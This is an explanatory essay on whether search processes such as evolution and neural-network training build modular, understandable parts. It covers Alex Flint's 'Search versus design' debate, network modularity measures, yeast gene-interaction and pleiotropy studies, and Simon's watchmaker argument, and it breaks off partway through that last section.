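# Whether search processes need to factorise what they build into abstraction layers

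## What do the two sides claim?

A system is modular when its parts fall into groups, called modules, whose members interact much more with one another than with the rest of the system. A car's modules include its engine, gearbox and brakes; a mammal's include its heart, liver and kidneys. Engineers divided the car into modules so that someone working on the brakes wouldn't have to think about the engine. The mammal's organs evolved without a plan, as variants arose and some reproduced better than others. Biologists and computer scientists have long asked why, and under what conditions, an unplanned process produces modular systems.

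AI researchers ask the same question about neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets these numbers by repeatedly adjusting them in whatever direction improves the network's score on a task. If training tends to produce separable parts with clear functions, researchers can hope to examine those parts and check how a trained network works. They can do little except test the network from the outside if its functions tend to be tangled together.

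In the essay *Search versus design* (2020), Alex Flint made a general case for the pessimistic view, arguing that evolution and machine learning don't need to build things from understandable parts. A reader replied in the comments that living things, which evolution made, are highly modular. The two writers disagree less than it first seems.

### Design: construction and factorisation

Flint uses "design" to mean building something piece by piece from materials the builder understands. His examples include bridges, web applications, sand castles and air conditioners. The builder alternates between construction and factorisation. Construction means putting materials together until something works. Factorisation means rearranging the result into parts that each have a short description, so that the builder can remember a part's description instead of its internal details.

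The loop is easiest to see in software. A programmer starts by writing one long function that calls a remote service and prints the reply, partly to learn what the service's documentation leaves out. Once the code works, she splits it into smaller functions, each with a line or two on what it does, what happens on an error and what format it returns. Then she goes back to building, using the new functions.

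Flint thinks that construction and factorisation each go wrong without the other. Too much construction produces spaghetti code, or a house where electricians have added new cables for years and never removed an old one. Nobody can hold the whole in mind, so work slows to dull trial and error. Software companies factorise too much when they settle on an elaborate set of parts before anyone has built anything. Builders find out what their materials do, and what they themselves want, by building, so parts designed in advance rest on guesses.

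The evidence for this picture of design is thin, as Flint acknowledges. He took notes every ten minutes while writing a small script for setting up projects on Google's cloud service, which took about five hours over three days. He spent most of that time on construction. He factorised in a few places, for instance when he took a loop that checks whether a slow operation has finished, with a time limit, and moved it into its own function. He was struck by how little of the work felt like trying out options and picking the best. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that people may well search through possibilities in their heads without being able to notice it, and Flint agreed that he should not rely heavily on introspection. The boundary between search and design may therefore be blurry inside a designer's head, but this does not affect the dispute about modules,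 which concerns what the two methods produce.

### Stories and abstraction layers

According to Flint, factorisation yields a part and a description of it. He calls a description of an artefact a *helpful story* when it is simple and accurate, and he uses both words in a particular sense.

A simple story has a form that people find convenient, which is different from being short. A set of interlinked database tables needs a long description, yet people who already have the underlying ideas follow it easily, while the mathematical notion of a ring has a brief definition that most students find hard. A story is accurate if a user can treat the artefact as if it were as simple as the story without being harmed or surprised. Flint also wants the story to indicate, as far as possible, where it is imprecise. He wants more than correct predictions, because a story may predict how an artefact will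 behave without giving a builder any way to use the artefact in making something larger.

An *abstraction layer* is "an artifact together with a helpful story about it". A standard length of timber is one example. The carpenter knows that it will bear the load of a shed, that it will not bend, and that a saw will cut it to any length or at an angle. He or she does not need to know anything about the sawmill. A database program is another example. Its users think in rows and tables and ignore where the bits are stored in memory.

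Flint's cloud script also includes a case where the story was wrong. One of his calls returned the error code that by convention means "forbidden", and he spent some time trying to repair his login details. The service returned that code for any project that did not exist yet. The part worked as built, but Flint had paired it with a story drawn from general knowledge of how such services behave, which he had never checked against the documentation.

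A third definition is recursive. A *comprehensible artefact* is an abstraction layer whose parts are themselves comprehensible artefacts, joined into the whole by a limited amount of further construction, which Flint calls glue. Some glue is unavoidable, since at the bottom there must be raw machinery that does the work, but he wants a ceiling on the amount at each level, so that a person who checks the artefact level by level never has to take in more than a fixed amount at once. One commenter noticed that the components of an ordinary neural network, tables of numbers and an elementary non-linear function, are easy to understand. Nearly everything difficult about a network lies in how these components combine, so without a limit on glue, any network would count as comprehensible.

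A car passes the test at every level, at least down to parts that a mechanic can name. Flint thinks a tree and the human body do not. His most instructive case is a network that tells pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. The network as a whole is an abstraction layer, because the description "a picture goes in, a label with a probability comes out" is simple and accurate enough to build on. But it is not a comprehensible artefact, because nobody can describe its inner parts in the same way. Flint's claim is therefore about whether people can understand the insides of what search produces, and he accepts that these products can sometimes serve as building blocks.

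### Search: construction without factorisation

Search, in Flint's sense, starts with a measure of success, then tries a great many candidates and keeps those that score best. It loops through two steps, construction and evaluation. In machine learning, evaluation computes the network's score and the gradient, which is the direction each adjustable number must move to improve the score. Construction then moves all the numbers a small step in that direction. The loop may repeat millions of times.

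Nothing in the search loop rearranges the network to make it easier to describe. "Search is pure construction, with no factorization," Flint writes, and he asks the question behind the dispute: "why should a search process factorize its constructions?" He sees no reason why it should. Human designers, he argues, need parts they can explain because a human mind can hold only so much. Trial and error selects on score alone, so an incomprehensible candidate always beats a comprehensible one with a lower score. He also argues that nearly all possible artefacts are unwieldy, so a process with no preference will almost certainly produce an unwieldy one.

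Search in this sense is older than computers. Another commenter pointed out that farmers have selectively bred plants and animals for about ten thousand years, with so little design that most of them probably did not know they were doing engineering. Drug development still involves a lot of search, and the same commenter drew a parallel that fits Flint's case well: doctors find it hard to know how far to trust a drug that nobody designed from an understanding of how it works.

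Flint ultimately cares about trust. He imagines training a network to sort lists of whole numbers. Even if it passes every test, nobody knows what it will do with longer lists or larger numbers than the tests contained. Before staking lives on it, he would want to take it apart, write down what each piece does, and check the pieces. It makes sense to write a sorting program by hand, but Flint observed that nobody knew how to do that for telling cats from dogs, while search was producing networks that did the job. He proposed automating design so that it could use growing computing power as search does. Comments on a related essay, *Reply to Paul Christiano's Inaccessible Information*, show how far off that was. One participant objected to talk of design as if engineers had never built sophisticated systems except by search. The other agreed that design's record in other fields gave reason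 for hope, but added that in AI search was for now beating it badly.

Flint qualifies his claim in two ways that make it weaker than the slogan about pure construction. He writes that the products of search are not built from abstraction layers "at least not nearly to the extent" that human designs are, which is a claim of degree. He also grants that trees and human bodies contain subsystems. He guesses that this is because the genome can store only a limited amount of information, which pushes natural selection somewhat towards things that divide into parts. This is in slight tension with the statement that search has no need to factorise. If a short set of instructions has to specify a large body, reusing parts may be nearly necessary, for reasons unrelated to whether anyone understands the result.

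### The objection and the reply

The commenter who objected quoted Flint's question about why search should factorise, along with his answer, and called the answer incorrect. The commenter argued that biological systems are highly modular at several scales. This phrase echoes John Wentworth, who has tried to explain why evolution makes them modular. The commenter also argued that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, will probably construct fairly modular minds too, and that modularity makes search more useful because it lets a search make comparatively isolated changes.

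The claim about organisms is an observation that biologists can check, while the claim about deep learning was a prediction in 2020. The claim about isolated changes describes a mechanism. It matters most to the argument because it would explain why search produces modules even though no one involved wants to understand the result. If changing the leg tends to disturb the liver, most changes do damage somewhere, and improvement is slow.

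The commenter also concluded that if search can produce "modularity and abstraction", there may be no need to replace it with automated design. Search could keep building AI systems, and people could use those systems to analyse what search had built. This conclusion depends on search producing abstraction, which the commenter pairs with modularity as if one implied the other.

Flint replied that he agreed, but that modularity is only part of what comprehensibility requires. Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, had found that image-recognition networks were somewhat modular but still very hard to disentangle. Trees are also modular in many ways, yet after centuries of study botanists are still working out how they function. Flint summarised his position as "comprehensibility equals modularity plus stories". People need the artefact to divide into subsystems, and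 they need an account of what those subsystems do so that they don't have to work it all out from scratch.

Flint explained the second term of the sum in an exchange with a different commenter. The commenter suggested that Isaac Newton would not get far in understanding a pile of modern smartphones, even though people designed every part of them. Flint answered that comprehensibility is a property of an artefact together with its documentation. He argued that Newton could understand a smartphone if he also had its documentation and the background knowledge needed to follow it, because people are born knowing no more about smartphones than Newton did, and some of them understand smartphones by the age of thirty.

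Flint conceded that search produces modules, and apparently also that modules help search. He still held that search can use modules without needing them, and that a module without a story is not an abstraction layer. It is hard to tell from the comment whether the commenter would have disputed either claim. Christiano had asked whether an artefact works because of its story or because it passed an evaluation, and the commenter treated that distinction as the key one.

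### Three questions in one

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from treating three questions as if they had a single answer.

*Does search need modules to succeed?* If so, some designs, perhaps all complicated ones, cannot be found by any search that works on a tangle. A successful search that produced a tangle would count against a general need for modules, while a task where searches fail without modules and succeed with them would be evidence that some searches need them. Finding modules in a finished product does not settle the question, because they could be a convenience or a by-product.

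*Does search produce modules, and under what conditions?* For this question, the finished product is the right place to look. But a single case in either direction proves little, because the answer may well vary with the task, the cost of connections, how candidates vary, and whether the goal stays the same over time. It also matters whether the modules came from search or from engineers. *Modularity is the Bedrock of …* (2026) describes modular designs across many areas of AI research, and calls deep neural networks inherently modular because they consist of stacked layers. The layers are modular, but engineers chose them before training began, so they are evidence of what engineers find useful. Evidence about search has to come from structure that training added within or across the layers.

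Flint's closing argument is about whether the modules that search produces are abstraction layers that people can use. For that, each module needs a simple and accurate description that stays true when somebody builds on the module or changes something nearby. The definition of a module doesn't guarantee such a description, because a group of parts may interact densely with each other and sparsely with everything else, and still do something that no human language can conveniently describe.

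Whether search needs modules, whether it produces them and whether they are of use are largely separate questions. Search might succeed without modules and yet produce them whenever connections are penalised. It might also need modules for hard problems but produce ones that no person can read. The original question, why search should factorise, is mainly about need. The objection from living things bears first on production, while Flint's reply is about use, so the objector and Flint could each be right about the question they were answering.

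### The vocabulary of evolution

Most of the evidence comes from biology and from computer simulations that imitate it, and both rely on a few terms.

An organism's *genotype* is the set of inherited instructions in its DNA. Its *phenotype* is the organism that develops from them, including its body, chemistry and behaviour. A *mutation* is a change in the genotype, and it may have a large effect on the phenotype, a small one or none. When one gene or mutation affects several traits, biologists call this *pleiotropy*. *Fitness* is, roughly, how many surviving offspring an organism with a given phenotype can expect to leave. *Natural selection* is the process by which genotypes that produce fitter phenotypes become more common, because those phenotypes leave more copies of them.

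A *genetic algorithm* is a computer search that copies this scheme. The program holds a population of candidate solutions, each encoded as a string of symbols, the genotype. For an electronic circuit, the string might list which component connects to which. The program builds or simulates the circuit (the phenotype) and scores it (the fitness). It then copies the better candidates into the next generation, making random changes and swapping pieces between strings, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of generations. Researchers like genetic algorithms because they can rerun evolution with one condition changed, which they can't do with mammals.

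Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, is also search by Flint's definition. Unlike a genetic algorithm, it usually works on one candidate rather than a population, and it calculates which small change would help instead of trying changes at random. So a result about genetic algorithms may not carry over to neural networks, or vice versa.

In these terms, modules in organisms are a puzzle because fitness depends on what the phenotype does. If two animals perform identically, they have the same fitness today, so selection cannot favour one for being more neatly organised inside. The neater animal's descendants may adapt more easily, as the argument from isolated changes suggests, but selection in the present generation cannot act on that later advantage. An account of how evolution produces modules must therefore explain how a future benefit affects selection now, identify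 a benefit that modules bring immediately, or show that they arise as a side effect of something else.

### Structure, function and variation

People who call something modular may have any of three things in mind.

A *structural* module is a group of parts with many connections among themselves and few to the outside. Someone with a wiring diagram can find one without knowing what the parts do.

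A *functional* module is a group of parts that together do one job and have little effect on others. The natural test is to destroy the group and see whether one ability disappears while the others survive.

A *variational* module is a group of traits that mutations tend to change together, and separately from other traits, so pleiotropy occurs mostly within the group. For example, a mammal's left and right forelegs are on opposite sides of the body and aren't specially connected to each other, yet a mutation that lengthens one normally lengthens both, because both develop from the same instructions.

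The forelegs show that variation need not follow structure. Function need not follow structure either, as a comment on Flint's essay illustrates with a program that runs across many machines. An engineer can divide the program by role, with some machines leading and others following, or by the kinds of data the machines share. Both divisions are real and they cut across each other, so the program's logic is in effect two-dimensional. The program has no single correct list of parts, even though people designed it and understand it.

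This distinction matters for the objection to Flint. When people say that organisms are highly modular, they usually point to organs and cells, which are modules of structure and function. But the claim that modules help search by isolating changes depends on modules of variation, which limit how far a mutation's effects spread. An animal could have distinct organs and a genotype in which most mutations disturb several of them at once, so the organs would do little to isolate changes. Flint's abstraction layers are closest to functional modules, but someone must also be able to describe their function simply.

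### Measuring modularity

For structural modules there is a standard number, the modularity score Q. It applies to a network, meaning a set of nodes with links between them, once somebody has proposed a way of dividing the nodes into modules. Q is the share of links that fall inside modules, minus the share that would fall inside by chance. As a formula,

Q = Σ [ l/m − (d/2m)² ]

The sum runs over all the modules in the proposed division. Here m is the number of links in the whole network, l is the number of links inside a given module, and d is the number of link ends at that module's nodes. A link inside a module adds two to its d, and a link that leaves the module adds one.

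The first term in the brackets is the module's share of all links. The second corrects for chance, because big, well-connected modules contain many links even in a network wired at random. Suppose someone cut every link in half and rejoined the halves at random. Of the 2m halves, d belong to the module, so a randomly chosen half belongs to it with probability d/2m, and both halves of a new link belong to it with probability of about (d/2m)².

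For example, suppose a network consists of two triangles, with one link joining a corner of one to a corner of the other, and each triangle is a module. The network has seven links, so m = 7. Each triangle contains three links, so l = 3, and its corners have two, two and three link ends, so d = 7. Each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² ≈ 0.429 − 0.25 = 0.179, so Q ≈ 0.36 for the two together.

If three links instead of one join the same triangles, pairing each corner of the first with a corner of the second, l is still 3 because the links inside each module have not changed. But m rises to 9, and every corner now has three link ends, so d = 9. Each triangle contributes 3/9 − (9/18)², which is 0.333 − 0.25, or 0.083, so Q falls to about 0.17, less than half its value with one link.

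With no links between them, the two triangles score 0.5, the highest score possible for a division into two modules. Putting every node of a network into a single module always gives 0. A ring of six nodes, each joined only to its two neighbours, has no clusters in any ordinary sense, yet it scores about 0.17 when divided into two arcs of three nodes. Here m is 6, and l is 2 and d is 6 for each arc, so Q is 2 × (2/6 − 1/4). This is exactly the score of the two triangles with three links between them.

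Researchers usually report Q for the best division their software can find, and a thorough search will find a passable one in almost any sparse network. A raw score therefore means little without a baseline, such as the scores of random networks with the same number of nodes and links. Q also depends only on the wiring, so a high score is evidence of structural modules but does not show what the modules do, how mutations affect them, or whether anyone could describe them.

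## Are living things built from modules?

Some parts of living things still work when biologists move them somewhere new. The smallest examples are inside proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a working shape, and many proteins contain *domains*, stretches of the chain that fold and function largely on their own. A domain fused to a different protein often still does its job. Cell biologists rely on this when they attach a fluorescent protein, originally from a jellyfish, to a protein they want to follow under the microscope. The combined protein glows, and it usually goes to the same place in the cell as the protein they wanted to follow did before.

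Larger parts can move too. When researchers swapped the receptor circuits of bacteria, the bacteria followed a different chemical. In fruit flies, switching on a single gene in the developing head gives the adult legs in place of antennae. That gene sets off a long series of other genes rather than containing a plan of the leg itself. Since the series runs nearly to completion in the wrong part of the body, the instructions for building a leg must be largely separate from the instructions for where to put one.

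Such cases prove that organisms have some separable parts, but they are a poor guide to how common these parts are, because biologists pick parts that look separable and seldom publish failed fusions. Leland Hartwell and colleagues argued in 1999 that cells are generally organised into functional modules, groups of molecules whose jobs are separable from those of other groups. Testing that claim requires looking at all of a cell's molecules or genes, not just those that look separable.

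### Metabolism as a network

Metabolism, the chemistry by which a cell turns food into energy and building material, is a natural place to start because biochemists have catalogued so many of its reactions. Researchers represent these reactions as a network, with a node for each chemical and a link between two chemicals if a reaction converts one into the other.

*Hierarchical organization of modularity in metabolic networks* (Ravasz, Somera and colleagues, 2002) analysed the metabolic networks of 43 organisms. It calculated each chemical's clustering coefficient, which is the share of possible links among the chemical's neighbours that exist. A chemical with four neighbours has six possible links among them, so if three exist, its coefficient is 0.5. The average was high in all the organisms, which suggests that chemicals form tightly linked groups.

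However, tight groups don't necessarily have clear boundaries, and Ravasz and colleagues acknowledged that none were apparent between sub-networks. They found a hierarchy in which many small, densely linked groups combine into larger, looser ones, which combine again. The pattern follows a power law, so no single module size stands out. In the gut bacterium *E. coli*, the groups overlapped closely with known metabolic functions.

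*Extracting the hierarchical organization of complex systems* (2007) checks that overlap more directly. The researchers used a program to find modules in the *E. coli* network from the links alone. For each module, they then identified the most common known pathway among its chemicals and calculated what fraction of the chemicals belonged to it. They concluded that the modules capture what biochemists currently understand about metabolism. The agreement is reassuring, but some of it was inevitable, because biochemists drew those pathways by following linked reactions and the program also grouped chemicals by their links.

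### High scores without modules

Every study that finds modules by searching a wiring diagram faces a more general difficulty, because networks wired at random have modularity too. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed this numerically and analytically in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (2004). They showed the same for scale-free networks, in which a few nodes have very many links and most have few. No evolutionary pressure towards modules had acted on any of these networks.

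This happens because links scattered at random leave some groups of nodes slightly better connected than others. A program that searches for the division with the highest Q finds the one that benefits most from these accidents. The formula's correction for chance doesn't help much, because it accounts for the links a given group would contain by luck, but not for the program having chosen its groups from an enormous number of possibilities.

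Large, sparse networks can score very well. The earlier ring of six nodes scored about 0.17 when cut into two arcs, but a ring of 100 nodes cut into ten arcs of ten scores 0.8. The larger ring has 100 links. Each arc contains nine of them and has 20 link ends, so it contributes 9/100 − (20/200)², or 0.08. Every node in this ring has the same surroundings as every other, and shifting all the cuts by three places would not change the score.

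Researchers usually get a baseline by shuffling the network's links while keeping the number of links at each node, running the same search for the best division, and repeating this many times. If the real network scores well above the shuffled ones, its modules are unlikely to be accidents. But the network may still not be highly modular, because with thousands of links, even a slight tendency to form groups can be statistically unmistakable.

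### The yeast interaction map

Another way to look for modules is to disable genes and observe the effects. In 2016 Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues did this for pairs of genes in baker's yeast, which has about 6,000 genes, in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*. Yeast can survive the loss of most of its genes one at a time, so single deletions often reveal little.

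Two genes interact, as the term is used here, when damaging both has an effect that can't be predicted from the effects of damaging each alone. Suppose yeast with one damaged gene grows at 90% of the normal rate, and yeast with a different damaged gene grows at 80%. If the genes don't interact, yeast with both damaged should grow at about 72%, the product of the two. If it grows at 40%, or dies, the interaction is negative. This can happen when each gene compensates for the loss of the other. If it still grows at 80%, the interaction is positive, likely because both genes contribute to the same piece of cellular machinery, which damage to one had already stopped.

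Costanzo and colleagues deleted the genes that yeast can do without. For the genes yeast needs, they used temperature-sensitive versions and kept the yeast at a temperature where those versions worked badly enough to slow growth but not to kill. They crossed the strains automatically and measured about 23 million double mutants covering 5,416 genes. They found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions. The average gene had about 100 negative interactions, or 2% of those tested, so most pairs of genes can fail together without any special consequence.

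Each gene has a profile, the list of its interactions with all the other genes. To make the map, the researchers correlated the profiles of every pair of genes and linked two genes if the correlation was above 0.2. Genes in a cluster therefore have similar profiles, but they need not interact with each other. Losing any gene in a cluster makes the cell vulnerable to much the same further losses, as one would expect if the genes contribute to one job.

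The clusters formed a hierarchy. Genes with correlations above 0.4 usually belonged to the same protein complex (several proteins that work bound together) or the same biochemical pathway. Between 0.2 and 0.4, these small clusters merged into broader processes such as DNA repair. Below 0.2, the processes merged into groups whose proteins work in the same compartment of the cell, such as the nucleus. The researchers measured only growth, so the groupings did not depend on what biologists already believed about the genes, although the researchers needed existing labels to name them.

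The researchers also used the clusters to predict what little-known genes do. One essential gene, known only by a catalogue number, had a profile like those of genes that cut messenger RNA and finish its ends. Messenger RNA is the working copy of a gene from which the cell makes protein. A mutant of the unknown gene cut messenger RNA poorly, and the gene's protein bound to two members of the cutting complex. Six other poorly understood genes had profiles similar to one another, with strong negative interactions with genes for moving proteins around the cell and with two genes for making certain amino acids. Mutants lacking members of this group absorbed less of the amino acid phenylalanine. Such predictions are better evidence for functional modules than a high Q, because an arbitrary division of the network would be unlikely to produce them.

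The interactions between modules also have some order. *Protein Complexes are Central in the Yeast Genetic Landscape* (Michaut, Baryshnikova and colleagues, 2011) describes groups of genes whose interactions are nearly all positive or nearly all negative. These groups often correspond to a protein complex or a process, or to the connection between two. When all the genes in one module interact in the same way with the genes in another, the two modules behave as units.

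But many of the cell's genes lie outside the clear clusters. Costanzo and colleagues could match some regions of the map to known processes, but these regions contained only 1,343 genes, about a quarter of those tested. They built the hierarchy from only 936 genes, each selected because it had at least one partner with a very similar profile. About 1,000 genes had few interactions and uninformative profiles. Some of these may belong to modules that matter only in conditions the experiment did not include, since a gene for surviving starvation does little in a well-fed cell.

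Other genes fall between clusters because they take part in many processes. One example is the gene for Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins work and controls many of the cell's signalling pathways. Costanzo and colleagues scored well-connected genes by how varied their interaction partners were. The highest-scoring genes often lay in the sparse parts of the map, and assigning them to a single module would misdescribe them.

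### How many traits does one gene affect?

The yeast map concerns modules of function, whereas research on pleiotropy, in which one mutation affects several traits, concerns modules of variation and is therefore relevant to the argument about isolated changes. *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping* explains that evolutionary biologists expect pleiotropy to be a handicap because the more traits a mutation affects, the more likely it is to damage at least one.

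Wang, Liao and Zhang (2010) studied large collections of yeast, nematode and mouse mutants in *Genomic patterns of pleiotropy and the evolution of complexity*. Most genes affected a modest number of the recorded traits, and the links between genes and traits fell into groups, with similar genes affecting related traits. Biologists call this pattern modular pleiotropy.

The opposite view is universal pleiotropy, in which every gene can be expected to affect every trait. Its best-known form is the "omnigenic" model that Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed in 2017. In this model, many places in the genome contribute to many traits indirectly, through the dense connections among genes within cells. The evidence comes mostly from genome-wide association studies, in which researchers compare the DNA of very large numbers of people to find places where those with one variant are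 slightly taller, say, or slightly more likely to have a disease.

How much sharing such studies find depends heavily on how researchers count traits. *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits* (Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compares two analyses of UK Biobank, a British database of health and genetic records. One sorted traits into broad domains and found signs of pleiotropy in more than half of the human genome. The other, by the same group as the 2025 paper, first merged traits that tend to vary together and found pleiotropy in 5.4% of the genome.

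Correlations between traits help explain the gap. If people with long arms also tend to have long legs, a variant that affects growth will appear to influence two traits. Merging correlated traits removes this double counting, but merging too freely would hide real pleiotropy. People also inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so two adjacent mutations that each affect a different trait can look like a single mutation that affects both.

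Barbitoff and colleagues also assembled a collection of about 150,000 links between genes and traits. Two of its four sources were databases of conditions caused by severe changes to single genes, one for humans and one for mice. The other two were association studies of common variants. In the human disease database, only 287 of 4,999 genes (about 6%) affected a single broad category of trait. In the association studies, 60% of the genes in one and 41% in the other affected a single cluster of traits. Whether most human genes count as pleiotropic therefore depends on whether one looks at severe changes to genes or slight variation in them.

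All four networks of genes and traits were significantly more modular than versions with their links shuffled at random. The raw scores were 0.12 for human disease genes, 0.21 for mouse genes, and 0.52 and 0.55 for the two association studies. Sparse networks tend to get high scores whatever their structure, and the association studies have about two and three links per gene, compared with about eleven in the human disease database. The scores therefore don't show that common variation is four or five times as modular as genetic disease.

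The two sides partly mean different things by "pleiotropy". Paaby and Rockman, in *The many faces of pleiotropy*, complain that biologists use the word in several incompatible senses, which makes genome-wide counts hard to interpret. One important distinction is between the pleiotropy of a gene and that of a mutation. A gene may have many roles in the body, while a particular mutation in it disturbs only one, perhaps by changing when the gene is active in a single tissue. Search works by trying mutations, so the pleiotropy of mutations matters more, and it tends to be lower than that of genes.

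Effect size matters just as much. A mutation could alter one trait greatly and a thousand others very slightly. A study of a few dozen mutant mice would then record one affected trait, while a study of half a million people might detect hundreds, and both results would be correct. The finding that most genes affect few traits is therefore best understood as a finding about appreciable effects, and it would hold even if the omnigenic model were true of very small ones.

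Highly pleiotropic genes can still contribute to adaptation. *Pleiotropy increases parallel selection signatures during adaptation from standing genetic variation* (2025) examined 1,775 genes whose activity had probably changed through adaptation to a new environment. Genes active in more tissues tended to change more similarly across populations, though the correlation was modest (0.26), and weaker (0.11) when the researchers measured pleiotropy by a gene's connections to other genes. Barbitoff and colleagues found that selection removes harmful changes to highly pleiotropic genes especially strongly, but that these genes also show more than their share of signs of recent beneficial change. These results count against the simple view that evolution can only make progress through isolated changes.

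### Yeast mutants away from home

Mutations matter to evolution only through their effects on fitness, so another approach is to skip the traits and count the separate ways mutations affect fitness. Kinsler, Geiler-Samerotte and Petrov (2020), in *Fitness variation across subtle environmental perturbations reveals local modularity and global pleiotropy*, did this with 292 yeast mutants from an earlier experiment. The mutants had evolved in flasks where sugar ran short and the yeast got fresh food every 48 hours. Most carried a single beneficial mutation.

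Each mutant had a short DNA tag, so the researchers could grow them all together with their ancestor and count the tags over time. A mutant whose tag became more common was fitter than the ancestor. The researchers repeated this in 45 environments. In 25 of these, conditions were so close to the original that the mutants' fitness differed little more than it did between repeats of the original experiment. The other 20 differed more from the original, with added salt, for example, or much longer waits for food.

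The researchers then looked for the smallest number of hidden traits that could account for the results. Their model gives the fitness of mutant *i* in environment *j* as

f(i, j) = p(i, 1) e(1, j) + p(i, 2) e(2, j) + … + p(i, k) e(k, j)

where p(i, 1) is how much the mutant changes the first hidden trait, e(1, j) is how much that trait counts in the environment, and k is the number of hidden traits.

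A made-up case with two traits shows why the environment matters. Suppose a mutation changes the first trait by +2 and the second by −3. At home the first trait has a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 0, so the mutation raises fitness by 1. In salty water the first weight is still 0.5 but the second is 1, so the mutation changes fitness by 1 − 3 = −2. Someone who had seen the mutant only at home would think the mutation affected just one trait.

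The real mutants showed a similar pattern. In the 25 environments near home, Kinsler and colleagues detected eight hidden traits, the first of which accounted for 95% of the variation in fitness. The three smallest added only about 1% to what the model could explain there. But in an environment where the yeast waited six days for food, a model with five hidden traits explained 25% of the variation, and adding the three smallest raised this to 46%. In salty water, a mutant's fitness at home did not help predict its fitness, yet the full model, built entirely from environments near home, predicted 72% of the variation.

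Mutants that had completely lost the function of a gene called *IRA1* were the fittest in the conditions they evolved in and among the least fit in salt. The loss seems to stop cells from switching to storing carbohydrate when sugar runs low. This lets them resume growing sooner when food returns, and the lack of reserves does them little harm until conditions become harsh. Kinsler and colleagues conclude that beneficial mutations may be "locally modular, but globally pleiotropic".

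The *IRA1* mutation looked like an isolated improvement because little else that it disturbed mattered in that flask. The isolation therefore came from the environment as well as from the yeast's genetic organisation, which complicates the idea that modules isolate changes. The eight hidden traits are statistical summaries that may not match anything a biologist could measure in a cell, and more precise measurements would probably reveal more of them.

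Later work from the same laboratory revises the account of how mutants behave away from home. In *Genotype-fitness mapping of adaptive mutants reveals shifting low-dimensional structure across divergent environments*, Ghosh, Kinsler and colleagues (2026) tested about 4,000 mutants in three basic environments: fresh food every two days, fresh food every day, and salty water. They made the same twenty or so small changes to each environment, such as raising the temperature slightly. If mutants look simple at home only because selection there favoured those with few side effects, they should look more complicated elsewhere.

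Three or four hidden traits were enough to describe the detectable variation in each of the basic environments, and sets of mutants that had evolved under different conditions gave a similar result. However, the traits that mattered differed between environments. Hidden traits inferred in one environment predicted only part of what happened in another, and one that contributed little when food came daily explained nearly 20% of the variation in the salt environment. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a cell has to do many things to thrive, but that only a few of them limit its growth at any time. A mutation may therefore have many side effects overall but only a few that matter in any one environment.

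Udekwu and Marx (2026), in *Does adaption require a complex symphony*, a commentary on the new study by Ghosh and colleagues, ask how three or four traits could describe a whole cell when studies of broad collections of mutants find around a hundred distinct patterns of effects. They answer that Ghosh and colleagues studied mutations from the first stages of adaptation. Thousands of genes can cause harm when they break, but mutations in only a few offer a large, quick benefit, and cells with those mutations take over a flask. They add that yeast growing in liquid faces far fewer problems than cells in nature, so a wider range of settings would probably reveal many more hidden traits.

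### How far "highly modular" is justified

The commenter's phrase is easiest to defend for functional modules. In the yeast experiments, researchers found groups of genes, at several scales, that do one job together, and they could use these groups to predict what unknown genes do. Even for functional modules, the phrase applies better to a cell's core machinery than to the whole cell, because most yeast genes fell outside the regions that the researchers could assign to a process.

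It is fair to call the structure of living things modular, but hard to justify calling it highly modular. Metabolic networks have dense groups nested inside looser ones, without the clear boundaries of a car's gearbox. A network may be slightly or much more modular than shuffled versions of itself, and there is no agreed score at which it becomes highly modular.

The evidence on variation matters most to the commenter's argument, but it also comes with the most qualifications. Mutations seem to have appreciable effects on fewer traits than universal pleiotropy (the view that every mutation affects every trait) would suggest, but the number depends on the mutation, how researchers count traits and where the organism lives.

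Contained effects may also be the wrong thing to look for. Altenberg (2005), in *Modularity in Evolution*, argues that the evolutionary advantages credited to modularity come from a match between the ways mutations tend to change an organism and the changes selection currently favours, rather than from modularity itself, and that modules make such a match easier without guaranteeing it. For instance, if a species needs four longer legs, a genotype in which one mutation lengthens all four will serve it better than one in which the front and back pairs change separately.

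## Can a blind search reach a complex design without stable parts?

The commenter who objected to Flint claimed only that modules make search more useful, but others have claimed that search can't get far without them. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram accepts that nature can produce highly complex behaviour from components of any kind, but argues that natural selection can mould a system towards a goal only if its components behave in simple and somewhat independent ways, "much as in traditional engineering". If he is right, the answer to Flint's question is that a search process should factorise its constructions because otherwise it will fail.

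An older argument for much the same conclusion comes with a calculation, which makes its assumptions easier to see.

### Two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning, and both men have to put down their work to answer. When Tempus does, his unfinished watch falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora joins ten parts into a stable subassembly, ten subassemblies into a larger one, and ten of those into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

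Simon supposed that the phone rings with probability 0.01 each time either man adds a part. Let E(n) be the average number of steps, including wasted ones, that it takes to finish an assembly of n parts, and let p be the chance of an interruption at each step. The watchmaker first has to get n − 1 parts in place, then take one more step, and with probability p that step sends him back to the beginning. Hence

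E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + p E(n)

Starting from E(0) = 0, this gives

E(n) = ((1 − p)^−n − 1) / p

For Tempus, n is 1,000 and the formula gives about 2.3 million steps. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies of ten pieces (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself). Each takes about 10.6 steps, so he finishes a watch in about 1,170 steps. Tempus needs almost 2,000 times as many steps as Hora.

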